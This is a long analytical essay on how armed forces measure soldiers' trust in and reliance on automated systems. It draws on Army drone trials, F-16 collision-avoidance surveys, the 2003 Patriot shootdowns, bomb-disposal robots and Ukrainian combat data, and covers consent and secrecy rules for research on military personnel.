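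*Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that more than 100 assessors gathered quantitative and qualitative data. They passed data to an analysis group called the Table of Knowledge, which advised on how ready the technologies were. Other staff wrote down more subjective lessons, such as how many drone batteries to leave behind, and combined them for briefings to senior leaders.

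The public has seen almost no measured results, so outsiders cannot check whether soldiers used the network well. When DefenseScoop asked what the event had shown about the network's capabilities and limits, the Test and Evaluation Command replied that the Army was still working on the results. The Army had already announced on 29 July, as the event ended, that it was ready to extend the network across the force (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). Its leaders may have seen preliminary findings, and almost a year of earlier tests also informed their decision.

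COA-GPT, an experimental AI planning aid from the Army Research Laboratory, was part of Capstone 6. DVIDS, the military's media distribution service, reports that the tool's designers aim to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, and that soldiers' feedback shapes the tool. The DVIDS report gives no figures on the quality of the plans or on how often planners accepted a bad one.

DefenseScoop's interviews with soldiers reveal more about how people rely on drones. On the first day, a team of scouts exhausted themselves trying to carry 11 batteries and a bulky case to an observation post, so they cut the load to two batteries. They considered leaving a marksman's rifle behind, hoping the drone could replace it, but still chose to carry their anti-tank weapons.

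The equipment soldiers leave behind is a good measure of reliance, because they may need it later. It is also easy to record by listing what each team carries before a mission. However, a team may leave a drone behind because they distrust it or because they are tired, so researchers also need to know the reason.

Flight distances could mislead researchers in the same way. The maker of the Bolt-M, an armed drone, lists its range as more than 12 miles, but Sergeant Ramontez Bennett had flown it less than half that far. Soldiers explained that they had to share the airspace with the rest of the division and preferred many short flights to a few long ones. The Bolt-M also overheated if it stayed in the air too long. A researcher who saw only the flight log might have concluded that operators were nervous about losing the drone.

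These accounts are anecdotal, and some are disputed. One soldier reported that the Rogue 1 drone took up to ten minutes to assemble or take apart and had a 30-second buffer. A spokesman for the manufacturer, Teledyne, called the delay "suspect" and asked what the user's specific problem was. Evaluators could settle the dispute over the delay in minutes with synchronised recordings of the controller and the drone.

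Some soldiers also didn't know whether their drones were connected to the new command network. The maker of the Bolt-M said that it was, but none of the soldiers interviewed said that theirs were. A short quiz about what the system was doing would be a useful addition to any trust questionnaire, because operators who misunderstand the system can calibrate their trust only by luck.

The drones were not very autonomous. Some could track a target or fly home after losing their link, and swarm software let one person fly three at once. But soldiers identified targets themselves from the video and decided which were worth attacking. Their experience is therefore evidence more about drones in general than about reliance on a machine's judgement.

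Project Sandhills 2.0, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, tested how uncrewed systems could help troops breach obstacles. According to Military Times, soldiers planned routes for small Bumblebee V2 drones and flew them. The project also included autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, drone swarms, mine detection and an anti-drone turret that needed a person's authorisation to act. Soldiers and companies collected feedback for later designs, but the article contains no measured results.

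The turret would have suited a study of reliance, because researchers could have checked each authorisation or refusal against whether the target was a hostile drone.

The Army uses "feedback" to mean anything from a complaint about a battery to a considered opinion on tactics, and engineers can often act on a single good comment. But comparing two drones, or this year's software with last year's, requires asking every operator the same questions under similar conditions. Complaint counts are not a reliable basis for comparison, because a system may draw few complaints simply because few soldiers used it.

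### What field trials add and what distorts them

Field trials show what operators have to do to keep a machine working. At Capstone 6, scouts who lost contact with a drone sometimes carried its antenna up a hill to restore the link. Specialist Christopher Frank admitted that this "might not be the smartest thing", apparently because it could expose their position, but said they would do it to hit the target. Relying on the drone put the scouts at greater risk, and a simulator with a dependable link would not have shown that risk.

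Field trials also expose conditions that nobody thought to simulate. One Wingman commander's touchscreen didn't register his fingers in cool weather, at about 13°C. At Fort Irwin, soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in ice water over the equipment to cool it. An operator who stops using a system in such conditions may still think highly of its software.

Immature prototypes distort the results mostly by lowering soldiers' trust in the system and their use of it. Soldiers who have seen a weapon jump may go on distrusting it after engineers have fixed it, and may tell their friends. Researchers can limit this distortion by recording the software version and every fault before each questionnaire, and by reporting trust ratings from missions without faults separately.

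A prototype's failure can also make the human-machine team look better. If the software doesn't work, a skilled crew takes over and gets a good score by hand, as seems to have happened at Fort Carson, and someone who reads only the score may credit the robot.

Having vendors and engineers on site can also distort the results. In the Wingman trial, engineers talked crews through a full practice exercise by radio, and participants said that having an expert on hand helped them remember how to use the controls. A unit in combat would not have that help, so it would probably use the system less or make more mistakes. Soldiers may also criticize a machine less when its designer is collecting their answers.

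Keeping vendors out has drawbacks as well. The 4th Infantry Division barred them from the training area at Capstone 6 so that soldiers would fight without contractor support. Teledyne then complained that its staff got very little time to train the operators, and vendors couldn't readily tell operator error from a malfunction. A reasonable compromise would be to train operators to a set standard beforehand, keep vendors away from the missions and give them the logs afterwards. If an engineer has to step in, an observer should record when and why.

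Exercise schedules can also distort the data. Crews normally do easier tasks before harder ones for safety, so practice and difficulty increase together. In the Wingman trial, each crew made only two live-fire runs, so one morning of technical trouble could have spoiled half the evidence. A large exercise involves thousands of people and must end on time, even if the drones start working late.

Units can also break up before researchers can follow up with them. The squadron whose scouts tried the drones at Fort Irwin held its final formation about a week later, before the Army deactivated it. Researchers would have to track down each scout in a new unit to learn whether the scouts trusted the drones more after six months.

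## Evidence from systems in service and in combat

From 2015 to 2018, researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots about a safety system that can take control of the aircraft. Exercises rarely allow such a long follow-up. The pilots flew with the system in ordinary service, where a mistake could kill them, a vulnerability that volunteers in a simulator lack. But researchers who study real use can't repeat a mission or deliberately introduce a failure, and they often can't establish what would have happened if the operator had acted differently.

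### F-16 pilots and automatic collision avoidance

According to *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model to Integration of the Automatic Ground* (Richardson, 2017), ground collisions were the leading cause of lost F-16s and F-16 pilots. In such a collision, the pilot may have passed out in a hard turn or lost track of which way was up. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) detects an imminent collision, it takes over, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force introduced it into the F-16 fleet in September 2014. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those willing to use it.

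Older systems only warned the pilot, which did not help a pilot who was unconscious, and false alarms made pilots distrust the warnings. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers of Auto-GCAS dealt with false alarms. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

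The developers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots stop regarding an automatic recovery as a nuisance and the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. For example, if pilots in a certain dive would resent any recovery that began more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment (an invented figure), the software would have 1.5 seconds in which to act without interfering with a pilot who is in control or letting the aircraft crash.

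Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, for 20 to 60 minutes each. These pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and it pulled up the way they had been trained to. Two chevrons on the head-up display come together as the aircraft approaches the point of automatic recovery. The pilots liked this cue because it helped them anticipate what the system would do.

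Squadron pilots had much less experience with the system. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reported that researchers planned to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea for the main study. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three yearly waves of results.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
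| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

The surveys and interviews add up to 721 responses from about 500 pilots, so some pilots must have taken part more than once. Lyons doesn't specify how many of the first year's pilots were still in the study in the third, and trust can appear to rise when sceptics stop answering. In an extreme case, if half of the 142 pilots in the first survey had trusted the system, those 71 could have filled all but six of the places in the third without anyone changing their mind. Selection on that scale is unlikely, and Lyons reports a consistent shift in what pilots knew and thought about the system. Separate results for pilots who took part every year would show whether individual pilots came to trust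 the system more.

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS and many were confused by it. Early errors added to their uncertainty. Some units flew with the system off, or turned it off for formation flights. Pilots trusted it more if they saw more benefit in it, thought it performed well, or tended to expect near-perfect performance from machines. The test community's good reputation also increased their trust.

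*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) is more positive about the first year. It concludes from the interviews that pilots generally trusted the system "appropriately", with a healthy scepticism, and tended to blame its faults on hardware. This is compatible with Lyons's "moderate at best" if a new system with early errors deserved only moderate trust. However, researchers would need to know how often the system activated correctly and incorrectly in service to establish that trust was appropriate. Lyons notes that activations outside testing were largely unknown, so "appropriately" is a judgement based on what pilots told the interviewers.

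The system's successes seem to have changed opinions most. By February 2015 the press had credited it with saving an F-16 over Syria, and Lyons reports that an early save greatly increased trust. He calls the later rescue of a student pilot, recorded on video, the tipping point. By the third year that video was "kind of legendary". In Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Lyons gives an early count of four pilots saved since 2014.

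About two-thirds of the pilots in the third year had still never experienced an activation, so their trust must have rested largely on training, the display and other people's accounts. That is a sensible way to learn about a system that most pilots will never need, and the video is strong evidence that it can save a pilot. But the video doesn't show how often the system fails or activates unnecessarily, and a failure is less likely to produce a popular video.

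The effect of the saves is also hard to isolate. Over the same three years, Auto-GCAS entered the training curriculum and pilots gained experience with a related function, which performs a similar recovery when the pilot requests it. Any of these could have increased trust. A short survey just before and just after pilots first saw the video would have tested its effect better.

Unwanted activations hurt trust less than the test pilots' concern about false alarms would suggest. Ho and colleagues were surprised to find that pilots did not think the activations hurt the system's reputation. In the second year, pilots became more worried about a new kind of nuisance activation, but their trust still rose. By the third year, a fix was coming, and pilots could understand and predict the problem.

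A technical explanation may have helped because a pilot who knows what triggers an unwanted pull-up can be ready for it in that situation and rely on the system elsewhere. Nuisance activations could still be harmful despite these results. The pilots who minded them most may have switched the system off, and a trust rating would not measure how often they did.

The chevrons had an effect the designers had not intended. The design assumed that pilots would fly as they always had, but Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground. The first-year interviews suggested that the chevrons could change how pilots flew, and by the third year pilots were using them in strafing (diving to fire at a target on the ground). A pilot who uses the chevrons to judge when to pull out may be safer than before, or may have started to pull out lower. Trust could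 be very high in either case, but researchers could find out which it was by comparing the heights at which pilots pulled out before and after the system arrived.

Using survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots, Richardson found support for a model in which people use a technology more if they find it useful and easy to use. But if pilots reported their use in the same questionnaire as their opinions, some of the agreement between the two may reflect a wish to be consistent. A better measure of use would be how much of the time pilots kept Auto-GCAS on when they were free to choose, as recorded in aircraft data.

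### The Patriot shootings of 2003

An investigation can reconstruct a single event in far more detail than a survey can. After the Patriot software mistook the American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, the aircraft was destroyed only because the tactical director ordered the launchers readied and the system was in automatic engagement mode.

The order to take the launchers off standby and the system's automatic mode were dangerous only in combination. The system could not have fired with the launchers on standby, and in manual mode someone would have had to decide whether to fire. A good log would record the order and the mode, but investigators had to ask to find out whether the director realised what the two would do together.

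In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published its findings on the earlier loss of the Tornado. As the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, the software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so it had less contact with other units that might have corrected the mistake.

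According to the British findings, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. In the F/A-18 incident, by contrast, the batteries fired seconds after an order that was not an order to fire. This difference helps explain why accounts disagree on whether Patriot operators had time to intervene.

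In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft, the poor sharing of information between air defence units, and a way of operating that left too much to the automation. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootings for the Army, argues that the Army automated the system without considering whether operators could supervise it properly. Training relied too much on routine drills and too little on practice in judgement, and the Army often gave demanding jobs to inexperienced crews.

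Hawley concluded that crews trusted the system uncritically in part because the Army had taught them to. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the manual requires the crew to do. A trust questionnaire that compares operators within a unit could miss the effect of training, because they would all have had the same training.

Investigations are good at tracing such mechanisms but can't show how common the mechanisms are. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the war. Patriot shot down the aircraft on two of those sorties, or about one in 20,000. It also engaged nine ballistic missiles, so friendly aircraft made up two of its 11 targets, or 18 percent. Both rates are correct, but a supporter of the system could quote the first and a critic the second.

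Neither figure measures reliance, which would require knowing how many times the software presented a friendly aircraft as a threat and how often the crew accepted the mistake. Two shootings out of four such mistakes would mean that crews accepted half of them, while two out of 200 would mean that crews rejected 99 percent and that the shootings were rare lapses by usually careful people. Investigators of a shootdown have little reason to search for cases in which a crew hesitated and the aircraft returned safely.

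One near miss did become public. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 pilot's instruments showed that a radar had locked on to him. He fired a missile at the radar, which turned out to belong to a Patriot battery. If he had flown away instead, the episode might have appeared only in the battery's own records.

Investigators also know the outcome, so after a shooting, following the software looks like blind trust. The crews that intercepted real missiles had similar training and may have trusted the software just as much, but nobody investigates them. Ideally, a study of whether uncritical trust caused the shootings would compare the crews that fired on a false classification with crews that faced one and held fire. Hawley's explanation is convincing even without that comparison because it fits the training and the sequence of events, but it doesn't show how much the risk would fall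 with better training.

### Bomb disposal teams and their robots

Interviews after deployment can reach people whose work leaves few public records. Julie Carpenter interviewed 22 men and one woman for *The Quiet Professional* (2013), her doctoral research at the University of Washington. All 23 were American bomb disposal personnel who used robots to inspect and disarm explosives from a distance. She asked them about their work, how they thought of the robots and how they felt when one was damaged or destroyed.

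Some operators gave their robots names or talked about them as if they were people or pets. They described frustration, anger or sadness when a robot was destroyed. They knew the robots were tools, and told Carpenter that these feelings did not affect their decisions. Some thought of the robot as an extension of themselves. Operators had such distinctive styles that colleagues could sometimes tell who was driving from how the robot moved.

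Few researchers would have thought to ask about these signs of attachment in a questionnaire about reliability. The signs also suggest that reliance can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the software's accuracy. If an operator hesitates to risk a favourite robot, a person may end up closer to the bomb. Carpenter raised the possibility that attachment could affect outcomes in this way, but the interviews did not establish that it had.

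The operators' statement that attachment made no difference is hard to test from memory. Most people would be embarrassed to admit that they had put a colleague at risk to protect a machine, and an operator could have hesitated for a few seconds without noticing. People also remember dramatic events better than routine ones, so an operator may recall in detail the day a robot blew up but have only a vague idea of how often it got stuck, lost its link or did its job.

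Self-selection adds to the problem, because people with strong feelings about their robots are probably more likely to volunteer for an interview about them. The share of the 23 who named a robot would therefore be a poor estimate for bomb disposal personnel in general. The sample also excludes anyone who died approaching a device on foot after a robot failed. More interviews of the same kind would uncover more types of experience but would not remove these biases.

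Carpenter's findings are most useful for deciding what to look for in other records. Researchers could check whether teams wait longer to send a robot they have used for a year than a new replacement. They would need to compare similar devices and account for the operator's skill, which also increases over a year. The robots were remotely controlled, so such a study would concern attachment and the decision to send a machine, not trust in a machine's judgement.

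### Ukraine's drone records

Ukraine probably has the largest collection of recordings of drones in combat. In December 2024 Reuters reported that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said the footage could be used to train AI to recognise targets and judge how well weapons work.

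Other records exist because units are rewarded for them. Under a government scheme that expanded in 2025, drone units submit video of their strikes and, once officials verify it, receive points to spend on drones and other equipment. The government can change the points for a type of target to influence what crews attack. The scheme strongly encourages crews to film successful strikes but gives them little reason to submit failed ones.

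Ukraine has also started to share its data more widely. In January 2026 Brave1, the government's defence technology body, and the American software company Palantir launched a "Dataroom" where developers can train and test models on battlefield data. The first datasets covered aerial targets such as Russia's Shahed attack drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister that month, also announced plans to let allies train their AI on Ukrainian combat data.

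Data that is ideal for training a detector may be of little use for studying its operators. A developer needs thousands of images with the drones correctly marked, while a researcher who studies reliance needs to know what the software marked at the time, whether the operator agreed, and what the operator did next. If the shared images include corrected labels but not the software's original ones, the researcher cannot tell whether the operator agreed with the software.

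Full-length video is more promising than a clip of a strike because it may show hesitation, a missed target or a change of course. It won't necessarily show whether the pilot or the software was steering in the last few seconds, and it doesn't show why a pilot took over. Mission Control, a tool for planning and coordinating drone missions in the Ukrainian forces' battlefield software, Delta, might supply some of the missing information. Researchers could match a record of every planned flight with the video to find the flights with no confirmed hit.

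Public descriptions of these systems focus on footage, targets and results. They don't make clear whether Ukraine consistently records the autonomy mode, software version, operator overrides and the cause of each failure. It may do so and have good reason to keep the records secret. The number of confirmed hits, which Ukraine publicises most, can't by itself show whether crews rely on autonomy appropriately.

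Many of the missions would involve little autonomy to study. Military Times describes Ukrainian ground robots, most of them remotely operated or with limited autonomy, that carry supplies and evacuate casualties. A thousand successful supply runs by remote control are good evidence that a robot can spare people a dangerous journey, but not that soldiers would be right to let it choose its own route.

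### What the records leave out

Suppose a brigade wants to know whether its drone pilots should use automatic guidance for the final approach to a target. It has 50 videos of hits under manual control and 37 of hits under automatic guidance, so manual control seems to work better. In this invented example, the brigade then finds the records of all 200 flights:

| Conditions and mode | Flights | Hits | Hit rate |
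|---|---|---|---|
| Light jamming, manual | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Light jamming, automatic | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Heavy jamming, manual | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Heavy jamming, automatic | 80 | 24 | 30% |

Automatic guidance had the higher hit rate under both light and heavy jamming. It produced fewer hits overall because pilots mostly used it under heavy jamming, when every method worked badly. There were 100 flights in each mode, so flight counts alone would not have revealed this. The brigade also needed to know the conditions in which pilots chose each mode.

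The pilots in this example relied on the automation more when they needed it more, but someone who had seen only the videos might have told them to stop relying on it.

Flight records can also be incomplete, because a drone's log can be lost when the drone is destroyed. If 60 of 100 drones return, and their logs show that operators overrode the software on six flights, the override rate for the recorded flights is 10 percent. The rate for all 100 flights could be anywhere from 6 percent, if none of the 40 lost flights included an override, to 46 percent, if all of them did. Operators may well have overridden the software more often on the lost flights, because something went wrong on those flights. Recording the operator's commands on the ground would narrow the range considerably, although jamming could still hide what the drone did.

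Pilots' accounts of Auto-GCAS have a similar survivorship bias, because only the pilots it saves can tell their squadron what happened. Crash investigators may recover data from the failures, but colleagues are likely to hear survivors' stories first and more often.

Near misses can go unrecorded because an operator who corrects the software in time has completed the mission and may see nothing to report. Yet in these cases the operator is relying on the software appropriately. If the record includes only uncorrected errors, a unit whose operators catch 95 percent of the software's mistakes can look the same as a unit whose software makes a twentieth as many mistakes and whose operators catch none.

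Ground truth is often uncertain even when the recording is complete. Drone video may show an explosion beside a vehicle without showing whether the vehicle still works or was a decoy. When Auto-GCAS pulls up an aircraft whose pilot is unconscious, the save is beyond reasonable doubt, but if the pilot was awake and may have been about to pull up, nobody can be sure whether the activation was a save or a nuisance. Researchers should be able to mark such cases as unknown, because forcing every case into "right" or "wrong" makes the results look more certain than they are.

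What people record also depends on why they record it. A targeting officer wants to know where the enemy is now and can discard an image that the software misread. A maintenance team records a broken motor but not the operator's reason for flying by hand. A unit that earns drones with its videos will edit them to show the strike. These records suit the jobs they were made for, but a researcher who combines them will still have no list of the times an operator accepted or rejected the software's answer.

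Reconstructing every mission would take too much work, but a random sample would often be enough. A unit could randomly select 200 flights at launch, before anyone knew how they would end, and record each flight's mode, software output, operator response and result, including flights that ended with a lost video feed. If operators overrode the software on 10 of the 200, the estimated override rate would be 5 percent, give or take about 3 percentage points. For studying reliance, those 200 flights would be more useful than thousands of videos that crews chose because the drone hit its target.

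## Consent, command pressure and secrecy

A unit that records how its operators responded on 200 drone flights is collecting data about its own members. Their commander can order them to fly, but in the United States nobody can order them to take part in research, so it matters a great deal which activities count as research on people.

### When an equipment test counts as research

The main American rules are the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human-subjects research, and DoD Instruction 3216.02, which applies the Common Rule to the armed forces and adds to it. The instruction's latest amendment, Change 2, took effect on 25 July 2025, according to Michigan State University's *U.S. Department of Defense*, a policy revised that December. The Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) reprints the previous version word for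 word, and that version matches the university's summary on recruitment, observers and pay while on duty. The Department of Defense's *Directorate of Human Research Protections (DOHRP)* page now lists the instruction under the same number with the prefix "DoW", for Department of War.

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A study of how tired operators respond to false alarms is probably research on people, while a test of whether a drone's battery lasts an hour is not, even though a soldier holds the controller. Calling the operator study a test doesn't by itself exempt it, because the instruction covers testing that involves humans, whichever budget pays for it.

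The instruction excludes operational testing, which federal law defines as field testing under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment works for typical military users. It also excludes surveys and reviews designed solely to assess a defence programme, if the results go only to the officials who run or oversee it.

Under that last condition, a team can hand out a trust questionnaire without research review if it keeps the results inside the government. If it also wants to publish what it learned about operators in general, it is probably doing research that needs review. Avoiding review is easier, but it means outsiders never see the data.

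Researchers can't decide for themselves whether a doubtful case counts as research. When the department conducts the work, only its designated human-research officials can decide. A university with defence support makes its own determination but must send it to a department official for review. Duke University Health System (2026) treats research as involving the department if it uses military facilities or deliberately includes military personnel. A university that funds its own study can still be subject to the department's instruction, because Michigan State University counts help to recruit participants as support.

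### Review, recruitment and pay

An institutional review board, a committee that weighs a study's risks and its consent process, must approve most research on people before it starts. Some low-risk surveys are exempt from full review. Surveys of military personnel usually need separate approval from the department, and surveys that cover more than one of its main branches need further approval. A questionnaire for Army and Marine operators therefore takes more paperwork than one for the Army alone, although comparing the two may be the purpose of the study.

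The lead researcher also needs approval from the command. The instruction forbids anyone in the chain of command from influencing subordinates to take part, and bars superiors from the room while researchers recruit those subordinates and obtain their consent. Officers and sergeants can volunteer at a separate session.

The review board must appoint an ombudsperson, an impartial observer from outside the research team, when a study carries more than minimal risk and researchers recruit participants in a group. The ombudsperson attends the session and checks that the researchers explain that participation is voluntary. The definition of minimal risk excludes occupational dangers, so researchers can't classify live fire as minimal risk because soldiers face it at work. But if a platoon would be firing anyway, and a study adds only questionnaires and a chest strap, a board may well judge the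 added risk to be minimal. Many studies of trust would then need no ombudsperson. A careful team could still invite one, though this would take up one person's time for each session.

Soldiers can receive payment for taking part while off duty, but generally not while on duty. The exception is up to $50 for each blood draw. This limits the use of money to make experiments more realistic. Players in Porter and Fealing's online game could win a small bonus for good decisions, but a similar bonus for on-duty soldiers would probably count as compensation. Researchers may have to use stakes from the exercise itself, such as losing a vehicle for the rest of the mission.

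Section 980 of Title 10, a federal law, covers defence-funded studies that do something to people mainly to measure its effect on them. A study that seeds failures by showing operators false targets, to see whether they catch them, appears to qualify. Unless the study is exempt, researchers must obtain consent in advance, and the defence department can waive this only for certain research on medical products.

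In a minimal-risk study, though, the board can let researchers leave out other details if soldiers know the risks and that they can refuse. They could perhaps warn operators that the system will sometimes be wrong, but not say when. Even that warning will make some operators more alert than they would be in service.

Britain has a more centralised system. Under policy JSP 536, the Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee reviews research on people that the ministry carries out, funds or sponsors. A single committee can apply one standard and notice when several teams want to study the same unit, but it can also delay research. British pay rules have also included a small allowance for personnel who take part in experimental tests, so a British soldier might be paid for a task that an American soldier does without extra pay.

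Such differences complicate the joint studies that Konaev and colleagues wanted. Under the American instruction, defence organisations doing research abroad are to ask lawyers whether the host country's law applies. Where standards differ, they must follow the one that protects participants more.

### An invented case: a platoon ordered to an exercise

Suppose a commander orders a platoon of 30 to a two-week exercise with an armed scouting robot. Researchers want trust ratings, body-camera video and heart-rate data, and plan to publish.

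| Activity | Can the commander order it? | What the researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the robot and operating it | Yes | Command approval to study it |
| Keeping the robot's logs | Yes | A ruling on the use of logs that identify operators |
| Giving trust ratings | Perhaps, in a survey for programme officials only | Voluntary participation |
| Wearing a body camera | Yes, for training or the after-action review | Consent, or the board's permission to reuse the footage |
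| Wearing a heart-rate monitor | Perhaps, to prevent heat injury | Consent |

Whether monitoring counts as research depends more on its purpose than on the device. Under the instruction, it isn't research if medics monitor heart rates solely to prevent heat injury. If researchers then use the same readings to study trust, that second purpose requires a new decision from the officials or the board. The research rules don't stop a commander from ordering soldiers to fill in a programme survey, although the rules on surveys might. Even if the order is allowed, soldiers may not answer candidly.

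Suppose 26 soldiers in a platoon consent to video and four refuse. A camera on a consenting operator will also record any nearby comrade who refused. The researchers can blur that soldier's face and mute their voice, but this takes hours of editing and may remove the conversation in which the two decided to override the robot. They could instead put the four in a squad without cameras, but that would change how the platoon is organised.

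The heart-rate monitor might reveal an irregular heartbeat that affects a soldier's fitness for duty, or raise a concern that leads to someone losing a privileged job. The consent form has to warn soldiers of such risks and advise them to seek guidance from their command or service before taking part if the study could affect their fitness for duty. A soldier who is privately worried about their heart may therefore end up discussing it with the superiors whom the rules keep out of recruitment.

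### How command pressure distorts the data

Keeping the sergeant out of the room removes only the most direct pressure. Everyone in the platoon still knows that the commander approved the study, and anyone who refuses stands out when the rest are wearing chest straps. Researchers could keep refusals private by letting those who refuse wear a strap that is switched off, which would require a few extra devices.

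Soldiers may also adjust their ratings to match their commander's opinion. If a commander has praised the robot to visiting generals, a private who expects the commander to see the questionnaire has good reason to inflate the rating. In a unit whose leaders dislike the robot, soldiers may rate it too low. In both cases the answers will agree, and a researcher could mistake obedience for a shared experience of using the robot.

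Pressure can change behaviour too, so logs don't avoid the problem. An operator who rejects a target marked by the software has to explain the mistake if the target turns out to be real, but one who accepts a false target can blame the software. If soldiers expect their scores to enter their records, some will accept calls they doubt, and the log will show overreliance by people who don't trust the system. Asking them in private why they accepted a call could reveal this, but only if they believe their answers will stay confidential.

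Anonymous forms are the cheapest remedy, but they make it impossible to follow individuals. If a platoon's average trust falls from 5.0 before the exercise to 4.4 after it, every soldier may have lost 0.6 points, or ten may have lost 1.8 while the other 20 didn't change. In the second case, a researcher would want to find out what happened to those ten. Soldiers can label their forms with codes they make up, but some will forget their codes. An outside team can keep a list that links names to codes, but it needs money and access to the unit.

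Removing names doesn't always protect people's identities in a small group. Anyone in the Fort Carson platoon, for example, would presumably know who was in Crew 7, whose low gunnery scores the paper printed. Combining the crews' scores would have protected Crew 7's members, but it would also have hidden that most of the failures came from one inexperienced crew.

Researchers can't promise complete secrecy, because consent forms for defence research must state that defence department representatives may review the records. A federal statistics law known as CIPSEA offers stronger protection. According to Michigan State University, a defence organisation can collect data under this law, which bars it from using them for anything but statistics or disclosing them in identifiable form without the person's consent. This protection should reassure soldiers who worry about their records. It would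 also prevent an instructor from using the data to identify the operator who most needs retraining, so a unit that wants both protected research data and data to guide retraining will have to collect two sets.

Published studies should at least report what soldiers were promised. The paper by Mezzacappa and colleagues on the Armaments Center's trust programme mentions neither consent nor ethics review. It is a short overview, and the team may well have obtained both, but readers can't tell whether the soldiers were free to decline or whether their leaders could see their answers, which one sentence could have explained.

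### Classified work and vendors' logs

The Armaments Center team had to screen transcripts from a classified setting. Such screening can remove the passages that matter most to a study of reliance, such as a soldier's explanation of when they would switch the robot off. Researchers could reduce the damage by reporting how many passages they removed and what general categories those passages fell into.

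Classification also limits who does the research. The department's human-research office has to approve every classified study of people, and Michigan State University doesn't accept classified projects. Government laboratories and contractors with cleared staff therefore do much of the work, and their critics may not be able to read it.

Unclassified reports can also be restricted. The Department of Defense labels technical documents with distribution statements. Statement A, which appears on its guidebook for testing autonomous systems, allows public release, while others limit a document to government agencies or their contractors. The department lists availability and security among the data problems that testers of autonomous systems face. The two often conflict, because restricting access to data makes them more secure but harder to obtain.

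Sometimes even the government lacks the data. Its rights to use a vendor's software and technical data depend partly on the contract and on who paid for development. A company may store logs in its own format, or on its own servers, and supply only a summary. If the summary counts an engagement as "successful" whenever the operator didn't intervene, an evaluator can't use it to find the cases where the operator should have intervened.

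An armed force can best prevent this before the purchase. The contract can require the vendor to provide complete logs in a documented format, including the software version and every operator command, and to let independent testers analyse them. Vendors may charge more or object that the logs reveal trade secrets, but an armed force that waits until after an accident to ask for them will have little bargaining power.

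### Who can check the results

Independent research matters because the people who know a system best often have a stake in it. Ribbit employees had the access and knowledge to help study trust in their company's aeroplane, but readers would be more confident if someone else had reached the same conclusions.

In the Pentagon, much of this responsibility lies with the director of operational test and evaluation, who reports to the Secretary of Defense rather than to the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46 and its contractor support ended, saying that some of its work was redundant. There was probably some duplication, since the services have their own test agencies, but those agencies belong to the organisations whose programmes they test.

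The cut also threatens research on how to measure trust. The Institute for Defense Analyses had long supplied the office with analysts, and several of its researchers helped create the TOAST scale. Staffing may have changed again by late 2026. But the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons relies on this office to set standards for data collected after fielding, and a smaller staff will have to choose which systems to examine closely.

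University researchers can't easily fill the gap. Michigan State University advises civilians who want military volunteers to find a military collaborator, who may work for the programme under study. Department of the Air Force rules require commanders to refuse help to an outside study if it would interfere with official duties, and reviewers must put official work first. Both rules are reasonable in an organisation that has to be ready to fight, but together they make access to operators least secure for studies with the fewest ties to the programme.

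### What to withhold and what to publish

The case for restriction is strongest when results are specific. If a report showed that crews accept 60 percent of false targets at night but only 10 percent by day, an enemy who read it would know to put out decoys at night. Knowing how long operators wait before they override a jammed drone could be just as useful. Results that look harmless on their own could also help an enemy when combined, such as a table of error rates from one paper and a description of the terrain from another.

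Openness has practical benefits for the armed forces too. Readers can catch the wrong total in the Fort Carson paper only because it printed each crew's scores, and other teams can learn from the flaws the Armaments Center reported in its questionnaire. Secrecy makes it easy to confuse a danger to soldiers with an embarrassment to a programme, and the officials who decide what to release may be responsible for both.

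Much of what outsiders need to know is of little use to an enemy. Researchers could usually publish the questionnaire, the number of soldiers who refused or dropped out, how they established ground truth, and whether operators did better with the system than without it. They could share error rates for particular conditions only with cleared reviewers who don't work for the programme or the vendor. Ukraine's controlled sharing of combat data with developers suggests that an armed force can open sensitive records to selected outsiders even during a war.

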